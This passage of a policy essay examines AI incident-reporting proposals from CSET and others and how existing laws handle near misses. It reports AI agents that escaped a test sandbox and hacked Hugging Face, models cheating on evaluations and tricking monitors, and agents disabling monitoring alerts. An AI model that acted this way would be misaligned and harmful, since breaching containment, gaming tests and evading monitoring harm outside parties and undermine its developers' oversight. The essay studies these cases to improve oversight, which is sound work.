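Under the proposal in CSET's 2025 report, companies would have to report incidents and near misses. The report uses the OECD's definition of an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. CSET's 2023 framework is narrower because it requires a direct link. The harms listed in the OECD definition include injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of rights. Damage to reputation is not listed, although it is one of the template's seven types of harm, so it is unclear whether a company would have to report a case that harmed only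 somebody's reputation.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, by chance or because someone intervened. A hazard is an unsafe condition that has not yet led to an event. The OECD treats near misses as a kind of hazard, but Dixon and Frase separate the two so that the law can require reports of near misses and not of hazards, for which they suggest voluntary reporting.

Dixon and Frase's example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are at the junction. In 2023, Hoffmann and Frase classified a car running a red light at an empty junction as only a harm issue, because nobody was in danger. Dixon and Frase do not mention the change. Their appendix describes a near miss as a case with "imminent potential for harm", which is closer to the 2023 definition and does not seem to fit the empty junction.

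The new boundary could greatly increase the number of reports. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses outnumber harm events by up to 300 to 1. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and it would probably vary widely between applications.

The boundary would be even harder to apply to chatbots. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and the user prevents harm by ignoring it, that looks like a near miss under the 2025 definition. A popular chatbot might have many such conversations every day, and its developer would not notice most of them.

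Dixon and Frase exclude hazards, along with hypothetical and systemic risks, partly because too many reports could overwhelm the system. Counting every missed stop sign as a near miss recreates some of that overload. They still have a good reason to want reports of near misses, which can expose a defect before anyone gets hurt and show what prevented the harm. Whether the law should require companies to report them is an open question.

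Practice in other sectors suggests caution about making near-miss reporting mandatory. *To Err Is Human*, a National Academies report on medical errors, recommends that mandatory reporting focus on serious harm and death. It recommends running voluntary systems separately, and describes how these can use near misses to find weaknesses early. Wei and Heim also find that mandatory systems generally cover severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary.

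NHTSA's order is much narrower than CSET's proposal. For driver-assistance systems, NHTSA requires a report only if the system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash and the crash was serious, for example because it killed somebody or set off an air bag. A company would not have to report a car that ran a stop sign without crashing. NHTSA also no longer requires companies to file a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare, or to report a crash that another company has already reported unless they have different information.

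In their 2023 CSET explainer, Frase and Dixon recommended controlling the volume of reports by setting different triggers for different events. A death might require a quick report with basic facts and a fuller analysis later. Police use of AI might require a report however small the harm, while a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs would require none. The 2025 template does not set such thresholds, so nobody can yet estimate how many reports the regime would produce.

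### Investigators and recorders

Even a complete report may not explain why an incident happened, especially if the company files it within days. Dixon and Frase therefore recommend an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. The agency could examine whether people trusted a system too much or why a safeguard failed. It could also look for similar cases that nobody had reported.

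The NTSB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations. Wei and Heim consider this an advantage, because companies cooperate more readily with investigators who have no power to regulate them. Companies that take part can also learn what the investigators find. But AI developers may be less cooperative, since they have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Dixon and Frase do not specify how the agency they propose would get evidence from a company that refused to help, and they leave the definition of a "significant" incident for later.

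Dixon and Frase also suggest exploring automatic recorders, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. The device or program would capture the system's surroundings and a "snapshot" of the model's technical data during an incident. They acknowledge that this could expose trade secrets or create security problems. A common standard would help because, as the crash data shows, the company with the best recording equipment may otherwise appear to have the most accidents.

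### The threat of lawsuits

Sean McGregor founded the AIID and reviewed both of Dixon and Frase's reports before publication. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that companies have a strong legal reason not to write down the harm their systems cause. In a US lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents through discovery, so an honest account of what went wrong could help people sue the company that wrote it.

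This risk has grown. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and plaintiffs in about 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability.

McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents. Governments already have well-established ways of sharing information about software vulnerabilities, and this work is less controversial than collecting evidence that could be used against powerful companies. They could expand to other harms once they have the staff and experience. McGregor welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, partly because it would start with voluntary reporting.

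A legal duty to report overcomes part of this problem, since a company cannot decide not to report. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found some evidence that requiring reports works. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the main US database on problems with drugs and medical devices came from device manufacturers that had to file them. Another study found that consumer complaints about identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

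Mandatory reporting cannot make a company keep good records, though. Wei and Heim warn that firms may document less if they expect their reports to end up in court. Companies also exploit vague rules. When some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies failed to report breaches in which thieves had also stolen the encryption key.

Legal protection can make people more willing to report. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit reports if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names and other identifying details. The regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. But protection does not guarantee participation, since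 a similar system for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies.

Wei and Heim explain that few systems both hold companies accountable and help an industry learn from its mistakes. The threat of punishment supports accountability but discourages the openness needed for learning. Dixon and Frase want their regime to do both. In 2023, Frase and Dixon listed the industry's fear of repercussions as a drawback of mandatory reporting, but neither of the later reports proposes protection from lawsuits.

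Evidence from other industries favours two separate systems. Companies would have to report serious harm to a regulator, and could report near misses, with legal protection, to a different body. CSET's template could serve both systems, but most near misses would have to be taken out of the mandatory one.

McGregor's plan may be easier to pass, but it would leave out much of the harm that CSET has studied. The Arkansas algorithm and Chicago's gunshot detectors, for example, caused harm without anyone hacking them. Wei and Heim focused on safety and rights and excluded AI security incidents, so their findings do not settle whether security is the right place to start.

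## Whether incident reports can warn of severe harm

CSET's researchers want incident data mainly to prevent known harms from recurring, but they also expect it to reveal new dangers early. If they are right, reports of small failures might warn of severe harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. CSET sets no threshold for severe harm, and none of these papers estimates its likelihood.

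### What CSET's authors say about prediction

The boldest reasoning of this kind predates the classification work. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) describe 12 fictional disasters and say that most build on real incidents. In one, driverless taxis mistake a singer's face on bus adverts for a pedestrian and brake suddenly, causing thousands of collisions. In the real case, a face on a bus advert fooled a Chinese AI system. In another scenario, a missile-defence system mistakes a strange glare for an attack and fires interceptors, and China retaliates. This scenario draws on a Soviet false alarm in 1983, which an officer recognised as false in time.

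The failure stays much the same in these stories, but the system becomes more important or more widely used. Arnold and Toner then use past accidents, with AI and with other technologies, to identify what makes a severe accident more likely. They list competitive pressure, complex systems, systems too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of the same model in use at once. The last factor can turn a minor flaw into a major one, because an error that would crash one car could crash any car in a fleet that runs the same software.

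The 2021 report argues by analogy from past accidents to worse ones. It makes a good case that such disasters are possible but cannot show how probable they are, and Arnold and Toner accept that their exact scenarios may never happen.

CSET's later claims are more modest. In 2023, Hoffmann and Frase wrote that potential harms "can often be predicted before real harm occurs", and that developers could use harm issues to find and fix weaknesses. In March 2024, Dixon and Frase expected AI harms to grow "both in scale and severity" because AI was becoming more advanced and more common, not because of a trend in the incident data. In January 2025, they added that near misses can help people detect new risks early.

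CSET's October 2025 report recommends tracking incidents to identify new risks "as they emerge". Hoffmann expects new capabilities to bring new ways of failing, which is a reason to keep collecting data but also to doubt that old data will be enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to map the pathways by which a model could create a systemic risk, and Hoffmann thinks the six harm mechanisms could be a starting point. They would give developers a useful checklist, but a list of past pathways cannot rule out others.

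### The risks CSET leaves out

In the appendix to the January 2025 report, Dixon and Frase place AI harms on a spectrum, from harm that has occurred to near misses, hazards, systemic risks and hypothetical risks. They exclude systemic and hypothetical risks from mandatory reporting because they consider these less urgent than actual or imminent harm and fear that reports of them would flood the system. Their example of a systemic risk is AI making people's ideologies more alike, and their example of a hypothetical risk is easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

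For systemic risks, this makes sense, because they do not happen as separate incidents.

The argument is weaker for weapons. Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Nobody has been hurt and nobody has tried to use the model this way, so the finding is probably a hazard under the 2025 definitions, and the developer could choose not to report it. Yet it could be far more urgent than many incidents that the law would cover. Such findings also wouldn't overwhelm a regulator, because only a few companies build models that advanced. Overload would come mostly from ordinary failures in widely used products, such as missed stop signs.

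The exclusion is only partial. If someone used a chatbot to plan an attack and the police stopped it, the case would fit the definition of a near miss, but the warning would come only once there was an actual plot.

### Do minor harms predict severe ones?

For incident reports to give warning of severe harm, three things have to be true.

1. Severe harms have some of the same causes as minor ones.
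2. Incident reports record those causes.
3. Somebody acts on the reports in time.

The first premise has a long history in industrial safety. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, argued that serious injuries have the same causes as the far more common minor ones. This is often true of similar accidents, but it can be badly wrong for accidents of different kinds. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its refineries were managing the risk of such disasters well, but preventing slips and falls does little to prevent an explosion. Similarly, a drop in chatbot errors would be weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

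A disaster may also have no single cause. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply normal accident theory to AI. According to this theory, serious accidents should be expected in complex, tightly connected systems, where small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They therefore examine the properties of a system close to an accident instead of looking only for root causes. On this view, an incident report should describe how fast the system ran, what it was connected to and whether a person could have stopped it. Reporters could include some of this under context and safeguards in CSET's template, but the template has no specific fields for it.

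The second premise fails for much of the current data, because the AIID relies on news reports. CSET's classification also has no severity scale, so it can't show whether incidents of a given type are getting worse. Hoffmann and Frase thought in 2023 that the database probably underrepresented incidents from before a system's release, because developers seldom publish information about that stage. Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but only for events the law covers.

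On the third premise, Frase and Dixon wrote in 2023 that incident collection needs "clear goals that support action" and people with defined responsibilities. The Boeing 737 Max shows that even an unmistakable warning can fail to prompt action in time. The same flight-control software contributed to two crashes less than five months apart, but regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after the second. A near miss would have been much easier to ignore than the first crash.

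### Harm without a precedent

Some severe harms might have no smaller version to learn from. No known pandemic was started with the help of AI, so incident databases contain none, but that is weak evidence that it will not happen. If people have used a model a million times without a catastrophe, a standard statistical rule implies only that the rate is probably below about three in a million. A billion further uses at that rate would produce 3,000 catastrophes. Even this limit assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, and a more capable model would break that assumption.

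Testing before release, the obvious alternative to incident reporting, may miss some risks. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend on context and may become apparent only after deployment, which they see as a reason to build a reporting system for adverse events. The argument is strong when the first cases do limited damage and developers can correct the system afterwards, but reporting offers much less protection if the first case is a catastrophe.

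### The break-in at Hugging Face

These problems arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test used AI agents, which act with little human direction, running on one released model and a more powerful unreleased one. Researchers had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had confined the agents to an environment without internet access. Without being told to, the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently looking for a way to do well in the test.

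About 700 agents took part in the breach over roughly two and a half days, according to a legal complaint California later filed. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets but did not affect other customer-facing models or services. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

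This harm was not severe, and it had some precedent. In 2021, Arnold and Toner described "reward hacking", in which an AI system meets its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. Researchers had repeatedly seen it in the laboratory. In one experiment, a robot learned to trick its human monitor into thinking it had done its task. Arnold and Toner hoped that developers would catch most such failures in testing, but at OpenAI the test itself caused the harm.

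A more recent warning came a few months before the break-in, when the evaluation organisation METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model was supposed to update a web app but instead took a screenshot of a fake version. This supports the first premise, since a minor failure and a serious one seem to have had a similar cause. But no one could have predicted from METR's finding which outside company a model would attack, or when.

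CSET's 2025 proposal would very probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Its definition of an incident covers developing AI as well as using it, so it would not matter that one of the models was unreleased. The intrusion imposed costs on Hugging Face and exposed customers' data, which plausibly counts as harm to property or a breach of legal rights. Even if a regulator found no listed harm, the event would still look like a near miss.

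The report would have told the regulator which safeguards were in place and how OpenAI responded, but it might not have answered some of the most important questions. Mackenzie Arnold (not CSET's Zachary Arnold) and Llerena ask in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) what instructions and incentives the agents had, how hard their environment was to escape, and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before. CSET's template has no field for earlier events of the same kind. The closest is "frequency", which measures how often people experience the harm. This is a serious omission for a system meant to give early warning, although Dixon and Frase say that regulators can add to their list.

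### Were there earlier near misses?

California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the Hugging Face attack "predictable" and one of "80 known incidents". The total does not show how many of the incidents happened before July or how serious they were.

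Under CSET's proposal, a company would have to report such cases if they counted as near misses, but not if they counted as hazards. If an agent escapes its test environment and an engineer shuts it down before it reaches another company, that is a near miss. If it finds a way out but does not use it, that is more likely a hazard. Many cases will fall between these, and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could call them hazards. METR's example of the faked screenshot would probably not qualify as a near miss, since there is no clear listed harm that it nearly caused.

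Companies might also see these events as ordinary test results. Dixon and Frase's 2024 study of incident reporting explicitly excluded companies' internal records, such as software bug tracking. But when a developer tests an unreleased model, early warning signs may appear only in those records. A mandatory reporting regime could capture these signs only if it specified which test failures count as near misses.

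### What existing laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 already require frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, to report "critical safety incidents". All three laws define the term identically, with four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the break-in fits none of these three.

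The fourth category does not require harm, but it has several conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think it is uncertain whether the break-in qualifies:

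- **Deception:** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every available means to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- **Evaluation:** The break-in happened during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. This condition is arguably met.
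- **Catastrophic risk:** This is the hardest condition to meet. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so its connection to a future catastrophe is indirect.

Another case seems to fit the fourth category better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is close to the law's wording about subverting a developer's monitoring, but the state would still have to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk.

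Arnold and Llerena see a basic flaw in these laws. They make reporting depend on whether a model deceived its developer or became more dangerous, but officials often need more information to decide that, and a report is supposed to provide it. The required reports also need to include little more than the date and a short summary, far less than CSET's nine components.

The EU's AI Act covers a broader list of harms but also requires reports only after one has occurred. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European AI Office. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition resembles the OECD one that CSET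 uses, but it excludes near misses, such as when an engineer stops an agent just before it causes harm.

In the United States, H.R. 9333 would begin with voluntary reporting, so it would not initially have required OpenAI to disclose anything. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

California eventually got more information, but through an investigation. Bonta's office announced the investigation in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The office alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance, order changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of profits, and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI replies that it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it is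 being singled out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

If the problem is that common, there is a stronger case for requiring every lab to report. Investigating one company after a breach cannot show whether its competitors have had the same near misses. The suit may also make those competitors more reluctant to keep detailed records, for the reasons McGregor gives.

### Reporting before harm occurs

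Arnold and Llerena propose instead that companies be required to report the information most likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks. This could be an unexpected event, evidence of advanced capability in a dangerous field such as biology or cyberattacks, or a failure of safety or security. Companies would have to report the theft of a model or the loss of control over one even if nobody was harmed.

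This test addresses two of the difficulties in CSET's proposal. It would cover a finding that a model can help make a weapon, which CSET leaves to voluntary reporting at most. It would also exclude most missed stop signs, because a regulator learns little from another example of a familiar fault. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to update the rules, so that companies could stop reporting a type of event once people understood it well.

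Arnold and Llerena also want reporting to begin before a model's release. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and governments may know nothing about them. Companies could report on these models periodically instead of rushing out an assessment before each launch. After an urgent incident, they could send a brief notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena warn against basing the reporting duty on a company's own risk assessments without setting minimum standards for them, because a company could then avoid reporting by testing less.

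The information must also reach someone who can use it. For threats to national security, Arnold and Llerena expect this to be the federal government, since states often lack the expertise and authority. But some state laws limit what officials can share about companies' internal use of AI. A state agency could therefore receive an early warning and be unable to pass it on to the people best placed to respond.

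The weakness of their test is that it relies on companies to judge what would surprise a regulator. After a bad result, a company can claim to have expected it. Regulators could limit this by naming events that companies must always report, such as an agent leaving its test environment without permission. OpenAI would then have had to report each escape when it happened, whether or not it thought the escape was important.
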